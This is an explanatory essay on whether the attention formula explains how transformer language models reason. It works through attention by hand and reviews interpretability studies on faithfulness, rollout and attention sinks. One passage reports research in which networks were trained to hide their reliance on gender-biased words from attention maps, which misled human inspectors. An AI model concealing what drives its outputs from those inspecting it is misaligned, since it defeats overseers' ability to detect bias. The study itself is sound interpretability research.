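# Does the mathematics of attention explain how language models reason?

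## How a transformer computes, and four questions about it

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for every word it could add, how likely that word is to come next. Most such models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The design relies on attention, an operation that lets the network use what it has computed for other words when it processes a given word. Because the formula for attention is public and fits on one line, writers often offer it as an account of how language models reason, or as evidence about what they can understand. Whether it can serve as either depends on what the formula computes and which question it is meant to answer.

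### From a text to the next token

Many English speakers would complete the text "Keep this in" with "mind". Before a transformer can process this text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units of the model's input and output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that a token may be a whole word or part of one. The splits can fall in odd places. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space comes before it and two ("R" and "alph") when none does. The three words of "Keep this in" make three tokens.

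The network looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, per token. The list had 512 numbers in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, and in large models it can have tens of thousands. The network also adds numbers that encode the token's position, because the attention formula by itself doesn't account for word order.

From here on, each position carries a running vector called the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers (GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, has 96), and each layer reads the running vectors, computes with them and adds the result back. After ten layers, the vector at a position is therefore the token's original vector plus everything those layers added. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers can read what earlier layers added.

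Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. Each head reads from the vectors at other positions and writes a result at the current one. The second is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which transforms the vector at each position without reading any other. So information moves between positions only through attention. To show what attention adds, Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token from the current token alone. At best, it can learn how often each token follows another. After "Barack", it could predict "Obama", but after "Keep this in", it would predict whatever most often follows "in", because it can't use the earlier words.

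After the last layer the network multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more matrix. This gives a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. One such run is a forward pass. To write a longer answer, the surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again. (Real models also rescale the vectors between these steps, which makes no difference to anything below.)

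### What engineers chose and what training produced

People chose the order of these steps, the attention formula, the number of layers and heads, and the sizes of the vectors. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has two halves of six layers each, with eight heads side by side, each working in 64 dimensions. One half processes the source sentence and the other generates the translation. Many later language models keep only the generating half, a design called "decoder-only". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on this design.

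Training sets the numbers inside a transformer; nobody chooses them. A head in that 2017 model has four matrices of 512 by 64 (or 64 by 512), about 131,000 numbers in all, so eight heads have about a million. An MLP layer has about two million. These numbers start out random. In training, the network predicts each token from the tokens before it, and an optimisation program then shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model for 100,000 such steps on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, which took twelve hours.

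A transformer's developers can print out every number in it, but the model is still hard to understand because nothing explains what each number does. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, contrast this with older symbolic programs, whose rules a programmer wrote. A language model acquires its procedures in training, and they have no obvious location in the network.

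### The attention formula, worked by hand

A head begins by multiplying the running vector at each position by three learned matrices. The products are that position's query, key and value. Query and key decide where the head reads, and the value is what it reads. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

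where d is the number of entries in a query or a key. The product QKᵀ contains the attention scores, one for each pair of a query and a key: multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up. Softmax turns the scores at a position into attention weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Multiplying by V then adds up the values in those proportions. A mask stops the head from reading ahead: every position later than the current one gets a score of minus infinity, and hence a weight of zero.

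Dividing by √d is a practical step that keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with 64 dimensions a typical score before the division would be around 8 in size. Softmax applied to scores that large gives nearly all the weight to one position, and the gradient, the signal training uses to adjust the model's numbers, then almost vanishes. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this was why unscaled scores did worse in larger heads.

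Suppose a head with d = 2 is processing the last token of "Keep this in", and its query there is (1, 2). These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Real heads usually have 64 or 128 dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues.

| Position | Key | Score | Score ÷ √2 | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep" | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.07 | (4, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 |
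| "this" | (0, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.62 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.06) | 0.06 |
| "in" | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.31 | (1, 1) | (0.31, 0.31) | 0.43 |

The score for "this", for example, is 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4. The three exponentials are 2.03, 16.92 and 8.34. They sum to 27.29, and 16.92 is 62 per cent of that. Summing the last vectors gives the head's output, (0.60, 0.37). A fourth learned matrix converts this output to the size of the running vector at "in", and the network adds the result to that vector.

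The word "this" has the largest weight in this head but makes the smallest of the three contributions, because its value vector is so short. Its contribution is about a seventh as long as the one from "in" and a fifth as long as the one from "Keep", which has a weight of only 0.07. A picture of the weights would therefore misleadingly show the head drawing mainly on "this".

In real networks, too, a position can receive a large attention weight and contribute little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a 2018 Google model with 144 heads, and measured each position's weight and the length of the vector it contributed in each head (*Attention is Not Only a Weight*, 2020). Earlier work had found that heads put remarkably large weights on separators, the markers that close each passage, but the separators' contributions were small. Separators with higher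 weights tended to have shorter transformed value vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two effects largely cancelled. For ordinary words there was almost no such relation (−0.06). Common words also contributed less than rare ones, because their vectors were shorter; the weights hardly differed. BERT is old and reads in both directions, which today's text generators don't, so these figures may not apply to them, but in any transformer a contribution is a weight times a vector.

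Suppose, in the same example, that the running vector at "in" is (1, 2) and this head's query matrix leaves it unchanged, so the query is also (1, 2). In another model, training might have produced a query matrix that rotates the vector by a quarter turn. The query would then be (2, −1), with the same keys and values.

| Position | Score | Weight | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep" | 2 | 0.64 | 2.58 |
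| "this" | −2 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| "in" | 1 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

The output is now (2.89, 0.32), nearly all of it from "Keep", the word a head would have to read from to help predict "mind". Both heads compute exactly the same formula. So does a head in an untrained network, where the matrices still hold their random starting values and the output is noise.

Elhage and colleagues measured this difference in a small model with one attention layer and no MLP layers. They tested whether each of its 12 heads copies, meaning that when the head reads from a token, it makes that token more probable as the next one. Random matrices would be expected to lower these probabilities as much as raise them. After training, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree, according to a summary statistic that they consider strong evidence but not proof. This copying can't be deduced from the formula softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V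 alone.

### Four questions

Someone who asks how a language model works may be after any of four things:

1. What operation does the network perform?
2. Which inputs mattered for this output?
3. What procedure does the trained network carry out?
4. Does it understand what it reads and writes?

The attention formula partly answers the question of what operation the model performs. The rest of the architecture and the learned parameters complete the answer, because anyone who has all of these can recompute a forward pass exactly. The question of which inputs mattered is about one output on one text, and the earlier example showed that ranking inputs by their attention weights can give the wrong order.

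The procedure is a description of what the trained network does across many texts, short enough for a person to use. One small part of such a procedure might be "If 'keep' came earlier and the current token is 'in', make 'mind' more probable." Elhage and colleagues found parts like this in their small models by splitting each head into a QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there and writes. Whether the network understands depends partly on what one thinks the word "understand" requires, so facts about the network can bear on the question without settling it.

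A complete account of the operation does, in a sense, contain the procedure. Elhage and colleagues rewrote their one-layer model so that every number in it refers directly to tokens, and concluded that there was "no longer any algorithmic mystery." But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, just one of the rewritten matrices has about 2.5 billion entries, far too many for anyone to keep in mind. They compare the result to understanding a large database in the sense of knowing what it means to query it. Their model had only one layer and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers with MLPs between them, and the heads in its later layers work on the output of earlier ones.

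Researchers faced the gap between operation and procedure before language models existed. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, a working paper on vision, complained that neurophysiologists had learned much about the single neuron but "deceivingly little about the meaning of the circuits they compose." He proposed describing an information-processing system at several levels, which he later reduced to three. The computational level states what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. His best-known illustration, summarised in the online notebook *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, is a cash register. Its computational level is the theory of addition, its algorithm is to start with the least significant digits and carry,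 and its implementation is wires and transistors. One algorithm can have many implementations. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, gives the examples of Python code on a laptop and a human sorting index cards by hand.

In Marr's terms, the procedure a trained network follows belongs to the algorithmic level, and the attention operation belongs to a lower one. Marr's 1976 version still had four levels, and attention fits well in the one between hardware and algorithm. He called that level "mechanisms", and his examples included adders and memories accessed by content. An attention head is roughly a memory of that kind, since it compares a query with the stored keys and returns mostly the values whose keys match. We learn little about the program a machine runs from knowing that it contains such a memory. Davies and Khakzar (2024) make the same point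 about networks in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. They argue that until someone has interpreted a trained model, all one can write down at the algorithmic level is "the forward pass", and they call that application of Marr's scheme trivial.

The scheme doesn't fit perfectly. Ku and colleagues observe that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The same learned numbers make up the machinery and encode the steps. Still, the levels are useful. At the computational level, training rewards predicting likely text, and from that alone one can expect a model to do worse when the right answer is an unlikely string, even on a task where likelihood should be irrelevant. The attention formula gives no reason to look for this effect. Ku and colleagues report a test of it on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97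 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in print.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the data-analysis methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor because engineers understand microprocessors at every level, from the overall logic down. Engineers who build a transformer start out understanding only its lowest level.

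### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers who try to supply the missing levels need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones, and people's sense of what sounds right is a poor guide. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the process that led to the model's output. Others had conflated these two qualities, though an explanation can easily have one without the other.

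They invent a case to show how far a convincing explanation can be from a true one. An explanation system highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. But every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. If a judge reads such highlights next to a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, a convincing but false explanation may be worse than none.

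Pruthi and colleagues trained networks on gender-biased data and added a penalty for attention to words such as pronouns. The networks kept using those words, but the attention maps no longer showed this, and people who looked at the maps thought the networks were unbiased. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes this work in a survey of the dispute over whether attention weights explain outputs.

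Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that raters who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out checking explanations against human-provided correct answers, because a model's mistakes need explaining just as much as its successes. They think a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness is unworkable, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out and will disagree with the model on some input. It makes more sense to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on what kind of input.

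Bibal and colleagues add the condition that an explanation has to make something clearer to somebody. Otherwise, the most faithful explanation of a network would be the network itself. The attention formula with all its numbers filled in, together with the rest of the forward pass, is perfectly faithful in this way but of no use as an explanation.

### Features, and why interventions count for more

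To explain the procedure, we need to know what the vectors inside the network represent. Researchers early on hoped that each neuron would represent one thing. Neuroscientists had a similar idea, the "gnostic cell", a neuron that would fire only for one's grandmother. Davies and Khakzar review why this hope faded for artificial networks. Several concepts can share one neuron, even in toy models, and one concept can be spread over many neurons. Much current work therefore looks for directions instead. A direction is a vector with the same number of entries as the vector it is applied to, and the dot product of the two measures how strongly the direction is present at that position. Researchers call a direction a feature when they have tied it to a recognisable property, such as "first name".

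One common way to look for such a property is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's vectors to predict, for example, which words are verbs. Ku and colleagues list many findings of this general kind, including internal patterns for places and dates, for whether a statement is true, and for the state of the board in models trained on games. The method has known weaknesses. A simple probe finds only what the network encodes linearly, and the network may not encode everything that way. A more flexible probe may learn to do the task on its own, in which case its success doesn't show that the network encodes the property.

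A larger problem is that even a flawless probe shows only that the information is present in the vector, not that anything later in the network uses it. Suppose a probe can tell from the vector at "in" that "Keep" came earlier. The network may use that information to predict "mind", or the information may be left over from some other computation and play no part in the prediction. Both explanations fit the observed pattern equally well.

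An intervention can separate them. The experimenter changes one thing inside the network, leaves the rest alone, and measures whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If the first story is right, removing the direction should make "mind" less probable. In activation patching, one kind of intervention, the experimenter runs the model on two texts, replaces a vector in one run with the vector from the same place in the other, and measures how the output changes. Neuroscientists similarly turned to optogenetics, which uses light to control chosen neurons, because recordings alone could not show which neurons caused a behaviour. Ku and colleagues report that experimenters have turned features in networks up or down and changed behaviour such as honesty or role-playing. A correct prediction about an intervention is stronger evidence than a correct description of what one saw, because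 there is no reason to expect a coincidental pattern to pass such a test.

Grimsley and colleagues, whom Bibal and colleagues discuss, object that one cannot isolate the link between attention and output from the rest of the model, so attention weights alone can't serve as a causal explanation. This objection is too strong if it is meant against interventions in general, since an experimenter can record what the rest of the model does in response. But it does raise a real difficulty, because "change one thing" can mean several things.

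In the worked example, deleting a token's contribution and masking the token can have very different effects. With the query (1, 2), the head's output was (0.60, 0.37). Deleting the contribution of "this" and changing nothing else gives (0.60, 0.31), a shift of length 0.06. Masking "this" instead, by setting its score to minus infinity, makes softmax redistribute its 62 per cent of the weight. The weight on "Keep" rises to 0.20 and that on "in" to 0.80, and the output becomes (1.59, 0.80), a shift of about 1.08. Masking "Keep" or "in" shifts the output by only 0.27 or 0.33 respectively. Masking "this" therefore changes the output most, even though "this" contributes least to it, because its main effect was to keep weight away from the other tokens.

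Kobayashi and colleagues interpret the separators in BERT similarly, as tokens from which a head collects almost nothing. It is less clear how much this matters for BERT's answers, because an earlier study they cite found that changing the attention weights on separators did not affect its predictions. Tests that erase the supposedly important words and check the output usually rely on the assumption that words contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list that assumption without endorsing it, and here it fails even with one head and three tokens.

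## Whether attention weights show which words mattered

An attention heat map shades each word of a text according to the attention weight it received. If a program sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the map might shade "waste" heavily in "what a waste of time", and a reader would naturally conclude that this word made the program classify the review as negative. Researchers in the 2010s published many such maps, often claiming that attention lets people see how a model works. But the invented numbers for "Keep this in" showed that a word can receive most of a head's weight and still contribute almost nothing to the head's output. In 2019, several groups tested whether this matters in trained networks.

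### The 2019 tests

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if a heat map explains a prediction, words with large weights should also rank as important on other measures, and moving the weight to different words should change the prediction. They trained networks on seven classification tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital discharge summary belongs to a patient with diabetes. They also used four question-answering tasks and one task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

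Most of these networks were bidirectional LSTMs, and none were transformers. A bidirectional LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word, once forwards and once backwards, keeping a running summary and producing one vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. So each weight applies to a vector that already contains information about the surrounding words.

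Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. "Leave-one-out" deletes the word and records how much the output changes. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the word's input changes very slightly. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDb film reviews, the average τ between weights and gradients was about 0.44. Ignoring ties, this means the rankings agreed on 72 per cent of pairs, while random rankings would agree on 50 per cent. On posts about hockey and baseball, the average was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other, and on one of the question-answering tasks it was −0.02. No average for the LSTMs reached 0.5 on either measure.

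The agreement was much better when an encoder that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM. The average τ with gradients was then between 0.50 and 0.79, depending on the task. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the LSTM mixing information between words before attention is applied, rather than from attention itself.

How much a low correlation counts against attention is debatable. Jain and Wallace say they don't regard gradients or leave-one-out as the truth about importance, though these two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with the LSTM's attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared explanation methods on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau report in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) that it concluded that agreement between methods can't be used to judge their quality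 unless the right answer is known.

Jain and Wallace also ran experiments that changed the weights, and these don't depend on any rival measure of which words mattered. They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative film review, the network's output was 0.01, on a scale where 1 means certainly positive, and shuffling typically changed it by 0.006. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In the same review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to words such as "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69, and for many texts the search came close to that maximum. Summaries of patients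 with diabetes were an exception, presumably because a few words in them reveal the diagnosis, and moving weight off those words changed the prediction.

An invented example shows how mixing makes such results possible. Suppose the final layer scores each position in "what a waste of", averages the scores using the attention weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, and uses the logistic function to convert the average to the probability that the review is positive. Without mixing, only "waste" is informative, and the scores might be 0, 0, −7 and 0. The average is −4.9, which gives a probability below 0.01. Swapping the weights of "a" and "waste" raises the average to −0.7 and the probability to 0.33. In an LSTM, the backward reading has already carried information about "waste" into the vector at "a", so the scores might be −4, −5, −5 and −4. The average is then −4.8 before and after the swap. After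 the swap, a heat map of the weights would highlight "a", although the network still depends on "waste".

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights identify which of the vectors entering the attention layer mattered, whatever words those vectors came from. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the network's answer changed. The tasks were sorting questions by topic and predicting the rating that went with a review, each with five or ten possible answers. In one set of models, which attended to whole sentences, they compared removing the highest-weighted sentence with removing a random one. In 84 to 90 per cent of test cases, neither removal changed the answer. When only one did, it was usually removing the highest-weighted sentence, so the weights were somewhat informative.

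They then removed items one at a time, starting from the top of a ranking, until the answer changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model with an encoder that mixed information across words, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance and that people shouldn't rely on it to justify a decision.

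### An explanation, or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the weights from the part of the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for every text, so perhaps no single trained network would produce all those alternatives. The alternatives are also easy to find, because a two-answer classifier reduces a whole text to one number, while an average IMDb review has 179 tokens whose weights can vary. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe attention as "providing an explanation; not the explanation," and add that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

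They backed this up with four tests on LSTM classifiers. They first gave every word the same weight, to see whether the tasks needed attention at all. On the two news tasks, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) barely fell, going from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news tasks because shuffling the weights can hardly change predictions that don't depend on learned weights.

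Next they trained eight copies of the same network from different random starting values to measure how much the heat maps vary from that alone. The maps were surprisingly stable on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). But the maps for patients without diabetes differed a good deal between copies, which makes Jain and Wallace's divergent maps for those patients less striking.

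To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the original network's predictions while producing different attention weights. On all four remaining tasks, they found networks with about the same F1 as the original, average differences in prediction between 0.014 and 0.036, and an average divergence in weights above 0.4. These alternative weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found text by text, but trained networks produced them, so two models can give nearly the same answers with very different attention weights.

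Finally, they tested whether a set of weights is useful to another network. They built a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation, forced it to combine the words using weights from elsewhere, and measured its F1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
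| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple classifier more than the weights it learned on its own, and the alternative weights did badly everywhere except on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute that exception to a few telltale words in the anaemia records, which are so hard to avoid that the alternative weights stayed closer to the originals. The test shows that the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary, because they pick out words that indicate the right answer in a given collection of texts. But this reflects the texts as much as the LSTM, which could put its weight on such words and still base a particular prediction on something else.

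Neither side won outright, partly because they were asking for different things. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should give pause to anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, which they say should be tested by asking people. Jain and Wallace hadn't done that, and Wiegreffe and Pinter left it to future work.

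There is limited evidence about how people respond to these explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter mention that Mullenbach and colleagues had people evaluate explanations based on attention weights over clinical text, and that users trust a system more when it produces written rationales after the fact. But greater trust doesn't mean that users understand the system correctly. In the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, attention maps misled people about biased networks.

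Transformers have replaced LSTM classifiers in most language work. A transformer has many attention heads in many layers, so there is no single heat map, and the results above can't simply be carried over. The reasons for distrusting attention weights in a transformer are more specific.

### Length, direction and sign

Since a head adds up weighted vectors, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed using the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. The correction is smaller for most words in BERT than for separators. Within a head, the lengths of the vectors before weighting typically varied by about 22 per cent around their average.

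Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their method on German-to-English translation, where people have marked by hand which words in a sentence pair correspond. Some attention heads in a translation system read from the German words, and earlier studies had tried to recover the matching pairs from the attention weights, with noisy results. Kobayashi and colleagues recovered them more accurately from the lengths of the weighted vectors. Their example also shows that weights are easy to misread. When "a" was the latest English word and the system was about to write "student", heads in the earlier layers focused on "ein", the German for "a", and heads in the later layers focused on "Schüler", the German for "student", so a reader looking only at the earlier layers might think that "student" came from "ein".

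A vector's length isn't enough either, because later parts of the network also respond to its direction. In the worked example, the contributions to the head's output were (0.30, 0) from "Keep", (0, 0.06) from "this" and (0.31, 0.31) from "in". Suppose the score of "mind" rises by the first entry minus the second. Then "Keep" adds 0.30 to that score, "in" adds nothing although it has the longest vector, and "this", with 62 per cent of the attention weight, lowers it by 0.06. Attention weights are never negative, so a heat map of them can't show that a word lowered the answer's score.

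Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often explanations misjudge whether an input supports a model's answer. Their test removes the input that an explanation ranks highest. If the explanation marks that input as supporting the answer, removing it should lower the model's confidence in that answer. They count a violation if confidence rises instead. They tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets, using LSTMs, convolutional networks and models that answer questions about pictures, two of which were transformers. They averaged over three ways of removing an input to guard against artefacts: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a blank.

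Raw attention weights and weights multiplied by vector length, neither of which can be negative, were among the worst methods. In some violations, the weights correctly ranked the parts of a picture by how much they affected the answer, but the highest-ranked parts pushed the model away from it. Methods that multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight did much better, and passed the test in a few settings. The worked example shows why. The score of "mind" changes by −0.1 per unit of weight on "this", and −0.1 times 0.62 gives the −0.06 found above. So information from the attention layer can be quite useful for attribution if one combines it with a measure of what the rest of the network does with each value.

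Lopardo and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a small classifier with one layer of attention and several heads. In their model each head's contribution to the prediction is the sum over tokens of

αₜ × (W vₜ)

where αₜ is the attention weight of token t, vₜ its value and W the final layer. A heat map shows αₜ and ignores the factor in brackets, which can be large or small, positive or negative. They compared several explanations of one prediction about the sentiment of a text. All methods marked "questionable" as important, but only two showed that it counted against a positive verdict. One of the two multiplies gradients by inputs, and the other, LIME, deletes random words many times and fits a simple model to the results. Attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, and no other method agreed.

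Lopardo and colleagues conclude that methods which perturb the input or use gradients are more informative than attention weights. Their model has no MLP layers and no residual stream, so the theorems don't describe a full language model. Adding those parts seems unlikely to make attention weights easier to interpret, though, and they cite work on small transformers that suggests it makes them harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues found that a transformer could process nested brackets accurately with nearly random attention in one of its layers. Li and colleagues studied how transformers learn which words belong to the same topic, and found that a network with equal attention to all words could do almost as well as possible, because its other parts compensated.

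### Mixing across layers

By the second layer of a transformer, the vector at a position contains information from other positions. A head in layer 20 that attends to the position of "this" receives information that the previous 19 layers have collected there, which may have little to do with the word "this". An LSTM also mixes information between positions before its one attention layer, but in a transformer the mixing builds up from layer to layer.

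Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout, a way to trace attention weights back to the original words, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They average the heads in each layer into one table of weights. The residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, so they mix this table in equal parts with one in which every position attends only to itself. Multiplying the tables of successive layers then gives each input word's share in each later vector. This is equivalent to multiplying the weights along every path from an input word to the later vector and adding the products, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains.

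Suppose a two-layer model processes "Keep this in". In the first layer, "this" has an attention weight of 0.8 on "Keep" and 0.2 on itself, and "in" attends only to itself. In the second layer, "in" has a weight of 0.9 on "this" and 0.1 on itself, so a heat map of that layer shows no weight from "in" to "Keep". After the half-and-half mixing, the weight from "in" to "this" is 0.45 and the weight from "this" to "Keep" is 0.4. Their product is 0.18, so rollout attributes 18 per cent to "Keep", 27 per cent to "this" and 55 per cent to "in".

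Abnar and Zuidema also tried a variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can then carry as much as its narrowest pipe, so "Keep" would get 0.40 instead of 0.18. They tested both on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", it should rely on "key" and not on "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded how the prediction changed, and compared the resulting ranking with those from attention. These are the average rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement:

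| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Above the third layer, the raw weights were nearly uniform and hardly agreed with the effect of removing words, while rollout and flow agreed with it fairly well. However, raw attention in the first layer did about as well as rollout in the last. Each vector in the first layer still mostly represents its own word, so the weights there do not need to be traced back to the input words.

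The improvement was much smaller on a pretrained model. With DistilBERT trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all close to zero. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticizes Abnar and Zuidema for comparing their methods only with raw attention, and for not testing them on any benchmark where the correct answer is independent of the model. Rollout uses only attention weights and ignores the MLP layers and the length and direction of the values, so it solves the mixing problem but none of the others. It also can't mark a word as counting against the answer, since products and sums of attention weights are never negative.

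### Attention sinks

Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout needs a correction before it is used on models that generate text. The mask in these models makes the first tokens available to every position and the last ones to almost none, so multiplying the tables layer after layer concentrates credit at the start of the text.

The imbalance is worse in trained models. Xiao and colleagues found that language models give a disproportionate share of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean, and called this an attention sink. This probably happens because, as with the separators in BERT, a head must distribute all of its attention weight even when nothing in the text is relevant to it.

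Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found a sink by accident while measuring how much attention language models give to tokens at different distances, averaged over all heads and layers. At a distance of 80 tokens, the average weight was between about 0.001 and 0.002, well below the 0.0125 each token would get if attention were spread evenly over 80 tokens. At a distance of exactly 100, attention rose sharply. In Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, it was 3.7 times as high as at a distance of 5. Their sampling had landed on the first token of the text, so they left that distance out of the analysis. Without this exclusion, a reader might have concluded that the model relies heavily on text 100 tokens back.

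### Tests on language models that generate text

The 2019 debate was about classifiers, but researchers have since asked similar questions about models that write text, and the answers have mostly been unfavourable to average attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why models sometimes use a word that the prompt tells them not to use. On prompts where the pull towards the forbidden word was strong, which is where most failures occur, the model did not on average attend more to that word or less to "Do not" when it failed. At the point where it produced its answer, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, while "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. A heat map of these averages would look the same whether or not the model was about to follow the instruction. However, the averages cover all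 heads, so they could easily hide a difference in one or two of them.

A comparison of this kind can't show what would happen if the attention were different. Dangal and Shakya tried to find out by changing it. They hypothesized that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens, collect information from the words around them and make it available further along. Some of their experiments supported this for OPT-1.3B, another model from Meta. Replacing prepositions with a neutral token damaged its predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances, but at none of them in Llama 3.2 1B.

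If the relays work through the attention they receive, giving them more attention should help. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention score of every function token, in every head and layer, before softmax. A constant of 2, the largest they used, multiplies the weight of a function token relative to any non-function token by about 7.4. The average weight on function tokens rose by only 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 24 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B, because these tokens also compete with each other.

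No model improved consistently. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B, the most promising candidate, improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse by up to 5 points.

Inserting new commas at clause boundaries, however, did help in several models, compared with inserting random content words. Part of the benefit may come from where the commas were, since the random words went into random places. Dangal and Shakya infer that function tokens matter because of what the network computes at their positions, not how much attention they receive. They reason that a new comma adds a position where the network can compute something, while the boost only increases attention to vectors that are already fixed. The vectors aren't entirely fixed,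 since a boost in every layer also changes the ones that later layers read. Still, moving a substantial amount of attention to tokens that seemed to matter didn't improve the models' predictions.

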